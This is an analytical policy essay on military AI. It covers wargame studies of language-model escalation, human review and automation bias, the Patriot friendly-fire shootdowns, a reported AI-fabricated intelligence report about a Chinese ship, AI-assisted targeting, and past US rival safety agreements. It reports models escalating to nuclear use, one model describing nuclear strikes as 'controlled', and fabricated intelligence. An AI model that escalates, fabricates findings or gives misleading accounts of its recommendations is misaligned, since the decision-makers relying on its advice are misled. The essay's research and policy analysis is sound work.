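None of the nuclear tests had human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to language models and to 214 people with academic, government, military or intelligence backgrounds, who played in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president on a confrontation near Taiwan between a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. They first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice. It misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews, and the teams had to decide what to do next.

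GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models did not imitate the experts better. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

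The models were especially bad at representing disagreement. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely argued, even when the researchers told the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions. A planner who used such a model instead of human advisers would lose the objections those advisers raise.

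Solopova and colleagues compared their six models with groups of business students who had played the same games. The models picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Agreement was highest for a wildfire in the United States and lowest for a dispute over the Arctic. Because the students were not experts, a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong.

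### From a game to a government

Payne's 95% figure for nuclear use is far from the real record, in which no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The games themselves explain part of the gap, since the players had no real cities to lose. Payne also told some players that their opportunity might not come again, and Touchent told the model in its prompt that its leaders expected it to win.

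Payne suggests that language models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also raises the possibility that governments have been lucky so far and that their restraint might fail under enough pressure.

Games with human players share some of these problems. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game knew that nobody would die, and as a group leaned towards an American perspective. A real decision would also involve allies, ministries and generals who want different things. One added instruction moved Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%, so neither rate is a good forecast of what a state would do.

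The games are better evidence about language models as advisers than as decision-makers. As Payne points out, nobody proposes to let the models make nuclear decisions, but defence ministries are already exploring their use to support people who make decisions in a crisis. A model that becomes far more aggressive when time runs out is dangerous even if it only gives advice.

### What a person's approval adds

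Governments usually answer this worry by promising that a person will make the final decision. How much that helps depends on how well the person checks the advice. People may show automation bias, accepting a recommendation because a machine made it, even when they have other evidence that contradicts it. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials might come to carry out a model's proposals with minimal thought, which would leave the model in charge in practice. They did not test this, since no person reviewed the decisions in their game.

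Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. An officer who examines the evidence independently and catches 90% of the errors lets two through, while a hurried officer who catches 10% lets 18 through. Both officers approved every action that went ahead, so both comply with a rule that requires only approval.

One result from Lamparth and colleagues' game suggests that experts may not adjust their trust enough. The researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither made a significant difference to the human teams' choices. This is weak evidence because only about 24 teams would have received each description, which is enough to reliably detect only a large effect, such as 30% of teams choosing an action in one group and 70% in the other. The teams were also setting rules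 for a weapon in advance rather than approving a particular strike.

Reading the software's explanation may not help the officer much either. Solopova and colleagues found that the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even though their actions grew more severe from round to round. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described a series of nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". An official who skimmed that text could think the model had recommended caution.

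Involving a person does not automatically prevent escalation, either. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, 65% of the human teams that began with de-escalatory actions took aggressive ones in the second move, compared with 73% to 86% for the three models. The better reason to involve people is that they might notice a mistake the software has missed, but they need time and access to the original evidence to do so. In the ship incident, the officials who found the error had looked more closely at the intelligence.

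A useful rule would therefore require testing how well people check the software's advice. Testers could give officers the same kinds of cases with no advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. If 10% of officers make a mistake unaided and 35% make it when the software recommends it, the advice accounts for the increase of 25 percentage points. Testers need the cases with correct advice because an officer who rejects all advice would catch every error but make the software useless. They should also repeat the exercise under time pressure, since people who check carefully when they have time may not do so in a crisis.

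### Recognition software in unfamiliar conditions

Just as Claude Sonnet was sensitive to changes in its instructions, software that finds targets in camera or radar images can be sensitive to changes in conditions, like the imagined drone that missed tanks in snow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that performance can deteriorate after deployment, and that faulty sensors could lead a system to select a target before an operator has time to override it. Their paper is a policy argument that cites other research for these risks and gives no error rates of its own.

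A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose the drone recognises 95% of tanks in summer but only 60% in snow, and a tenth of the test images show snow. Its overall score is 91.5%, so it passes a test that requires 90%. A standard that required 90% in every listed condition would reject the drone, or at least bar its use in snow.

Testers need to test for deliberate interference separately from bad weather, because an enemy will look for a pattern or signal that fools the software and use it repeatedly. This requires a team that actively tries to deceive the system. The result depends on the team's skill and knowledge of the software, so two countries could report the same score after attacks of very different quality.

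### What a shared test could include

CSIS proposes that the United States and China commit to testing any AI system before using it to support nuclear, military or crisis decisions. The tests would look for a tendency to escalate, bias towards particular countries, invented information and vulnerability to manipulative prompts. They would also check whether people keep real control. As in Kahl's proposal, neither government would have to share code.

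Washington and Beijing would find it hard to agree on a maximum escalation rate. Jensen and colleagues stress that their questions often have no objectively correct answer, and Washington may see a blockade as a measured response while Beijing sees it as reckless. The two could more easily agree that advice should be consistent, which testers could check by describing the same crisis in different words or languages. This test would have flagged Claude Sonnet's drop from 93% to 17% without anyone having to decide which figure was right. Less time can be a good reason to change a recommendation, so tests that vary the deadline should instead check whether the advice becomes extreme.

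Recognition software is simpler to grade, because there is a correct answer to whether an object in a picture is a tank. Rivals could apply the thresholds that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose without revealing which images they used. They could likewise set a threshold for the people who supervise a system, by requiring officers to catch a minimum share of planted errors.

Any standard would also have to specify how many trials are enough. Claude Opus never launched in 30 English runs when its side was already winning, but its true launch rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a launch, which is much harder to do with a drone or a group of officers than with a chatbot.

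The questions would have to stay secret. Jensen and colleagues held back their full set because future models might learn from it, which would spoil the test. The two governments could publish the method and a few sample questions and write the rest separately, but each would then have to trust that the other's questions were hard enough. They would also have to test the whole system, including the instructions users add, and retest it whenever the model or the instructions change.

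## What military operations and defence ministries' own rules show

Soldiers were supervising software that recommended targets long before armies had chatbots. The US Army has used Patriot, a highly automated defence against missiles and aircraft, since the early 1980s. Patriot uses written rules rather than modern AI to classify objects, but its crews, like an officer reviewing a model's advice, have to notice when the machine is wrong, often in very little time.

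### Two friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and all three airmen aboard died.

As the Tornado began its descent to its base in Kuwait, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. Criteria based only on Iraq's arsenal could have been much narrower.

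Patriot then sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. FlightGlobal reports that its equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working.

The battery was in "autonomous mode", which here meant that it lacked its own communications suite and worked largely apart from the wider air-defence network. The operators still decided whether to fire. They were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to watch and had less than a minute to decide, as FlightGlobal also reports. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, which includes the missile's flight. The operators saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired. The UK Ministry of Defence found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

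The two governments explained the accident differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's failed transponder for the misidentification. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament there was no single cause. The British inquiry also criticised Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine, rules of engagement and training. The British explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because repairing one aircraft's transponder would still leave any other aircraft whose transponder failed at risk from overly broad criteria.

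A similar mistake brought down the F/A-18 about ten days later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. If three posts each miss an error 10% of the time and work independently, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But if they all rely on the same kind of radar and the same classification rules, they could all miss it almost as often as a single post would.

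Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the danger. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 40,000 sorties during the invasion. If all of them passed within view of a Patriot battery, the batteries shot down about one in 20,000. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 ordinary flights would have had a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. A trial in which a few aircraft switched off their transponders and descended towards the battery would have been much more informative.

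Caplin said the Ministry of Defence was implementing the inquiry's recommendations, according to The Independent's *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado*. The American general in charge of air defence asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes his concern about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on the problem, later wrote about it for CNAS (2017), which attributes it to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

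An international norm requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because people approved the shot. A technical standard could have, if it had required trials with silent transponders and a pass mark for crews as well as software. It would also have had to limit how many enemy missiles could be missed, since the easiest way to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft is to fire less often. The United States did not need a treaty to want such a standard, because it had killed one of its own pilots and two allied airmen. Its main difficulty was finding the fault before it caused deaths in combat.

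### The false report about a Chinese ship

The public can check much less about the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and the other accounts mostly repeat theirs. The number of sources behind each claim varies, as the version by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) shows.

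| Claim | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The intelligence was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

No government has published the intelligence report, the date or the ship's name. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that a defence official said the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans. It is also unclear exactly where the analyst worked. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* places the analyst at Special Operations Command and says the information about the cargo came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.

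Some retellings make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different people. War on the Rocks presents it as fact that a war almost started. Four sources make it fairly likely that US forces prepared an interception, but the claim that this almost led to war rests on one person's judgement.

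The 1993 search of a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, is a reason for caution. The United States accused the ship of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, with American advisers present, and found none. The episode caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting. An armed boarding at sea during a war would have been considerably more dangerous, though it still might have ended in a diplomatic row.

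The Yinhe incident also shows that American intelligence can be wrong about Chinese cargo without AI. The Chinese edition of the state newspaper Global Times, 环球时报, reports in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026) that some social media users made a similar objection, accusing the US military of blaming AI for its own poor analysis. The newspaper also recalls the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

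In CNN's account, AI both produced the wrong conclusion and made it look like a standard report. One of CNN's sources said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in American intelligence, The Indian Express reports. Officials also described pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, different parts of the government use different tools, and the government has no single standard for verifying their output.

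Rules on autonomous weapons would not have covered this, since the software did not control a weapon. A rule requiring analysts to label AI-generated findings and attach the original evidence would have been more useful. A label might have prompted someone to ask for the cargo manifest before any aircraft took off.

Washington could adopt such a rule by itself. An agreement with Beijing could also let it ask about a suspicious ship, although asking would warn the owner if the suspicion were correct. Shen Yi of Fudan University argues in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that the two countries can build ways to manage such risks without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

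### AI-supported targeting in recent wars

In February 2024 US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that software from Project Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Maven uses AI to find objects in images and other data. The strikes hit more than 85 targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes Moore's remark as the US military's first public statement of this kind about particular strikes.

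Bloomberg, which interviewed Moore, also reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Such figures are rare, and they make the imagined drone that missed tanks in snow plausible. These recognition rates don't show how many strikes hit the wrong thing. A person who checks Maven's suggestions might catch most of its mistakes, and Maven might still be worth using because it can search far more images than people can.

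The best-known error figure from a war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by their likelihood of being militants. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. He wrote that the army approved its use after a check of several hundred cases found it 90% accurate. At that rate, it would have marked up to 3,700 people by mistake. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

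The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If Abraham's sources are right, the army knew roughly how often the system failed and decided that this was acceptable, so better testing would not have changed its decision. Only a norm that set a maximum error rate or a minimum standard of review could have made a difference, and states have agreed on neither.

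AI's role is least clear in the case with the clearest failure. In late February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, an American missile hit an Iranian school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports an estimated 120 children killed. It also cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information. Military Times cites an earlier CNN report that Central Command had used outdated data that did not show the school.

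Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted intelligence and flagged possible targets during the campaign. But in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing who said that humans were responsible for the error. An outdated database entry can mislead a human planner as easily as it can mislead software.

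AI could still be linked to the strike through the speed of the campaign. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. At half an hour per target, careful checks would have required 21 officers working for 24 hours without a break. Planners can check many targets before a war begins, but those checks become outdated if nobody repeats them.

The law of war already obliges attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets, so a new statement of principle would have added little. A more specific requirement might have helped, such as having the software block a target unless someone had confirmed within the past month what the building was used for. Testers could check such a rule by listing a school in the database under an old military label, much as they could plant errors in laboratory tests of officers.

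### Failures that stay secret

These cases are not a fair sample, so they can't show how often military AI fails. The Tornado's crew belonged to an ally that held its own inquiry and had a parliament to inform. Leaks revealed the ship incident, and the school case became public because so many children died. The press would probably never report a targeting error that hit an empty field or that an officer caught in time.

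Published failures are therefore weak evidence of which country has safer systems. Suppose one army has ten serious failures a year and the public learns of three, while another has thirty and reveals none. The first will look more dangerous although it has a third as many failures. There is no comparable public record of AI failures by the PLA, which also has not fought a major war since 1979.

Even a complete list of failures would not give an error rate without a count of successful uses. The Patriot record is unusual because it includes both. The Pentagon has not published how many intelligence reports its staff write with chatbots or how many of those turn out to be wrong.

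### American rules and the people who enforce them

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon must pass a review by senior officials before formal development and another before it enters service. The officials consider whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. They also consider whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and whether it will stop or request instructions if it cannot.

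The directive also requires realistic tests, including against an adversary who takes countermeasures. If developers change the software, they must test it again to check that the change has not broken anything else. If the imagined drone had been American, these tests should have revealed its failure in snow, provided that the testers counted snow as a realistic condition.

The requirement for senior review has significant gaps. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Human-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden attack are exempt from the reviews, though not from testing, and this exemption would generally cover Patriot. The chatbot in the ship incident and the databases behind the school strike were not weapons. The senior reviews would therefore probably not have applied to any of the American failures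 described above.

The 2023 version of the directive was still current in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI. But the Pentagon has fewer people to check the tests that the directive requires. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to about 45 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to give an independent view of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Months before the cut, the office had issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

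Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save about $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own trials, so the cut did not end operational testing. But the service running a trial usually wants the weapon, and an independent office can report bad results to Congress even if the service would rather proceed. Nobody has published evidence that the cut has caused an AI failure, though secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

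The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 adds pressure to move quickly. Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and ordered the department to give AI tools to its three million military and civilian staff. His memorandum calls for making the latest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. In it, he also accepts that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

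Thirty days is probably too short to find out how well intelligence officers catch the new model's mistakes, especially if the tests include tired officers and tight deadlines, though it may be enough to put a chatbot through thousands of invented crises. The Pentagon told The Daily Beast that it remains committed to rigorous verification of intelligence, but one of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how human involvement would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire, according to Hindustan Times.

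### What outsiders can see of the PLA

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The closest public rule is a regulation on testing military equipment that took effect in February 2022. State media published a summary but not the full text. According to the summary, equipment goes through performance tests, operational trials and further assessment after it enters service. That sequence makes sense for AI, whose performance can change outside the test range, but the summary includes no pass marks or guidance on testing software that learns from data.

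China also has military software standards, such as GJB 5000, which sets out how developers should manage their work. Following such a process can reduce coding errors, but it does not by itself show whether a recognition system works in fog or whether its operators trust it too much.

Procurement notices show more about what the PLA wants to buy than about how well the systems work. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, researchers at Georgetown University, examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts from 2020 in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). They found that the PLA was buying AI for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predictive maintenance, among other uses. Such notices can name a product and its supplier, but they do not give test results, and the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear in them.

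Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled a list of 26 military systems from public information for 2019 to 2024, and it reflects the difference in openness. Twelve of the systems are American, and four of those were already in use. Three are Chinese: a chatbot called ChatBIT, a large aircraft that carries drone swarms and an uncrewed patrol ship. None of the three had gone beyond a demonstration. The PLA may have announced less, so the list does not show that it had put no AI into service.

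Some signs suggest that procurement has not followed the written rules. In July 2023 the department that buys the PLA's equipment publicly asked for information about corruption in purchasing since 2017. The notice did not mention AI, but bribery could let a poor system pass its trials. Chinese strategists also express concern about unreliable AI in their own journals, but this is not evidence of what happens at test ranges.

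China acknowledges the danger in principle. A 2021 Chinese position paper, quoted in War on the Rocks, warned of "strategic miscalculation" and escalation from military AI. Outsiders cannot see whether that concern led to any additional testing, who can stop a system from entering service, or how often anyone has done so.

### Whether national rules follow international norms

By early 2023, international norms on military AI came partly from US policy. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, two years before CCW members held their first meeting on autonomous weapons. In February 2023, a month after revising the directive, Washington launched its Political Declaration on military AI, which recommends some of the same practices to other governments.

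More recently, the United States has kept its domestic directive while rejecting global rules. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), it told a UN committee that it sets "the global gold standard" for responsible military use of AI and called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". The directive partly supports the "gold standard" claim, because few countries have published anything as detailed, but the cuts to the testing office weaken the claim.

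It is impossible to establish whether China's international position on human control or its military's internal rules came first. The 2022 testing regulation came a few months after the position paper, but it covers military equipment in general, and nothing in its public summary connects the two. Chinese officials may have turned their international language about human control into secret instructions, or they may have used it only in diplomacy.

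Neither country had much to copy, either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that no binding standards govern how armed forces design, validate or deploy military AI. American safeguards therefore depend heavily on whoever runs the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so a defence secretary who finds it too slow can rewrite it without asking Congress or any foreign government.

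## What past safety agreements between rivals show

Agreements between rivals might keep weapons safer for longer than national rules do, because a defence secretary can quietly drop a domestic rule, while a rival watches whether a government keeps its promises. Since the 1960s the United States has made several such agreements with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and once it simply told Moscow how to make Soviet nuclear weapons harder to misuse. Some of these measures probably prevented clashes. Others failed, or coincided with an improvement that had other causes.

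### The lock that Washington described to Moscow

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code that senior commanders control. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them.

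In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write that Washington shared basic lock designs with the Soviet Union. They say it could do so because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A rival who learns that a bomb has a combination lock still doesn't know the combination, or how to build a better bomb. A lock on Soviet weapons lowered the chance of a disaster that would harm both countries, without changing the military balance.

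There is little evidence that the disclosure changed Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union later used its own coded locks, but its leaders had reasons to want them anyway, since they worried about their officers' loyalty. The case still shows that a state was willing to help its main enemy.

Washington later withheld the technology from China and Pakistan. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes the difference to the technology's complexity. A government can explain a simple device in a speech or a short paper, but sharing a complex one requires know-how that engineers can teach only by working together, which exposes secrets. Ding therefore expects governments to share complex safety technology only when their experts already have strong ties. Later American locks fit his description of complexity. They could disable a weapon after too many wrong codes,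 and they sat deep inside the warhead, so explaining one in detail would also mean explaining part of the warhead.

### Why China did not get it

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is an insider's account that only partly fits Ding's theory. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997. One of his predecessors, Harold Agnew, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen and brought home a Chinese request for help with the locks. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

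The legal reason for refusing to share nuclear weapon locks with China looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested a bomb before 1967. The treaty also forbids giving anyone a nuclear weapon or control over one, but sharing a lock would do neither. Rivalry doesn't explain the refusal either, since the United States and China were cooperating against the Soviet Union in 1982. Complexity could explain why the United States did not share its newest locks, but not why it did not offer the simple version, which it had described in public 20 years earlier.

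By the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons experts knew each other fairly well. Chinese scientists visited Los Alamos in 1988 and 1994, and Americans toured the Chinese test site in 1990. After Hecker's visits in 1994, he and his colleagues concluded that China had designed its weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. The weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", which means that an accident that sets off the conventional explosive at a single point won't produce a significant nuclear yield. The Americans also suspected that Russia had by then helped China with locks.

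Hecker recommended cooperation on weapons safety, among other subjects. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, because much of Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the Pakistani and North Korean weapons programmes. This is a problem for Ding's argument, because earlier contact did not lead to permission to cooperate on weapons safety. He could reply that the contact was shallow compared with that between American and Russian laboratories. Hecker also points out that American and Soviet scientists met as peers, because the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had conducted about 45 and would clearly have more to learn.

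In 1999 the Cox Report, from a US House committee, accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but judged that it had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also warned against ending scientific contacts, but Washington ignored the warning, and cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped.

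Several years later the Chinese general in charge asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The official who ran the American laboratories could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the cooperation never resumed.

China meanwhile made some of the safety improvements itself, but its tests show how hard it is to separate safety from strength. Chinese scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. In 1996 China claimed to have tested a device with explosives that are much less likely to go off by accident. But it had also held a test during the week of Hecker's visit, without his knowledge. According to a history by Hui Zhang that Hecker cites, that test demonstrated principles for advanced warheads that later let China put several warheads on one missile.

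Work on guarding nuclear material continued through China's civilian institutes and had more visible results. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved physical protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes that the cooperation made all Chinese nuclear sites more secure, but he writes elsewhere that Americans aren't sure how much China's military sites adopted, because direct contact had ended. The more cautious statement is more reliable, since he championed the cooperation.

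Even the civilian work has since lost official support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). It held an unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts near Beijing in July 2026.

### Which parts of AI resemble a lock

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) credits earlier contact between experts for the success with the Soviet Union, and concludes that Washington should start talking to Chinese AI experts now in case it needs to cooperate later. Ding's explanation fits the Soviet case better, because in 1962 American and Soviet weapons laboratories had no joint programme and a public speech was enough to convey the idea. Early contact may still be worthwhile for AI, which is much harder to explain in a speech.

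RAND's stronger point is that many AI safety methods also make AI more capable. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it safer but also better at whatever its owner wants. The problem is worse for weapons, because in target recognition robustness is nearly the same as capability. If the United States taught China how to keep the imagined drone from mistaking snow-covered tractors for tanks, China would make fewer tragic mistakes, but its drone would also be better at finding American tanks in winter.

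Making a system safer can also lead its owner to take more risks with it. American officials worried that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it trusted the locks on them. RAND similarly fears that China would use more trustworthy AI in more dangerous roles. It concedes that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same methods anyway, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter.

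Some safeguards for military AI resemble the early locks on nuclear weapons. A drone could shut down if it left an agreed area or lost contact with its operator for too long. One government could explain this safeguard to another without revealing how the drone finds targets, and a rival would gain little from it except a drone less likely to wander. The safeguard would not stop a drone from correctly following a reckless order, just as a lock does not stop an authorised launch.

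Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. They warn that joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets or give someone the chance to plant a hidden flaw. They think shared protocols and research on verification carry less of this risk. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured the size of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites without needing to learn how the bombs worked.

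### The hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The US and Soviet governments set up a hotline in 1963 to shorten such delays. They used a teletype link rather than a telephone, partly because written messages are less likely to be misunderstood.

The Moscow-Washington hotline had its clearest success in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the US Navy launched aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet ships in the area might otherwise have read the launch as the start of an American intervention. Nobody can prove that they would have, but the message addressed the kind of ambiguity that worries planners.

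The line could not settle disputes over what each side wanted. During the next war in the region, in 1973, Moscow threatened to send troops and the United States put its nuclear forces on higher alert, although the two governments had plenty of ways to talk. War on the Rocks reports that President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. By then, Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails.

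Both sides must also be willing to answer when the other uses a channel. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. China then declined a call from the American defence secretary, saying the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for one. Routine use of a channel helps. The two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone, so staff on both sides were used to replying.

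AI makes it harder to explain an incident to a rival. Johnson knew why his aircraft were in the air, but a commander whose drone swarm has done something unexpected may not know the reason when the rival asks. The rival could easily take an honest "we don't know yet" for a lie. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 would have to deal with this problem.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

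In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. Ships on both sides regularly shadowed each other, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at the other side. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 banned simulated attacks, including pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. It also introduced special signals for ships to announce what they were about to do. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents.

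The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement set no fixed minimum distances, so neither navy had to give up any mission. It also protected sailors' lives, which made it easy for officers to support. By most accounts, serious incidents became rarer, but the first big nuclear arms agreements were also signed in 1972, and calmer relations might explain the drop. Better evidence that the agreement worked comes from the early 1980s, when relations were terrible but the navies kept meeting and largely followed the rules.

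These agreements broke down where the governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were exercising what they considered a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters, a right Moscow did not recognize. Drones may weaken the rules in another way, because they carry no crew who could be killed. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the same sea and, according to Washington, hit its propeller and forced the Americans to crash it. Russia denied any contact. The Russian pilot might have been more careful around a crewed aircraft, although losing a drone also gives its owner less reason to retaliate.

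The United States and China started with much less. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 provided for meetings but set no rules for pilots. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew for 11 days. Despite three years of consultations, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in China.

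In 2014 and 2015 the United States and China added voluntary rules for encounters between ships and then aircraft. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts in two years, more than in the whole previous decade. American officials then reported a sharp fall after Biden and Xi met that November. Because the rules had not changed, the fall probably came from orders at the top, which suggests that the rules restrain pilots only when leaders want them to.

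The meetings also depend on politics. China suspended the maritime consultations in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the two militaries met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November. Earlier in November they held separate talks in Washington on crisis communication. In Shanghai they reviewed how the encounter rules had worked over the year and agreed on topics for 2027. Neither the Hawaii nor the Shanghai meeting produced published figures on dangerous encounters, so outsiders can't tell whether safety has improved.

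The two countries also still disagree about American reconnaissance flights near China's coast. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu (2026), China's statement on the Hawaii meeting praised communication between the militaries but also condemned "close-in reconnaissance", the kind of flight that led to the 2001 collision. Washington considers such flights lawful. Rules of behaviour can make intercepts less dangerous, but American aircraft will keep flying these missions and Chinese fighters will keep intercepting them.

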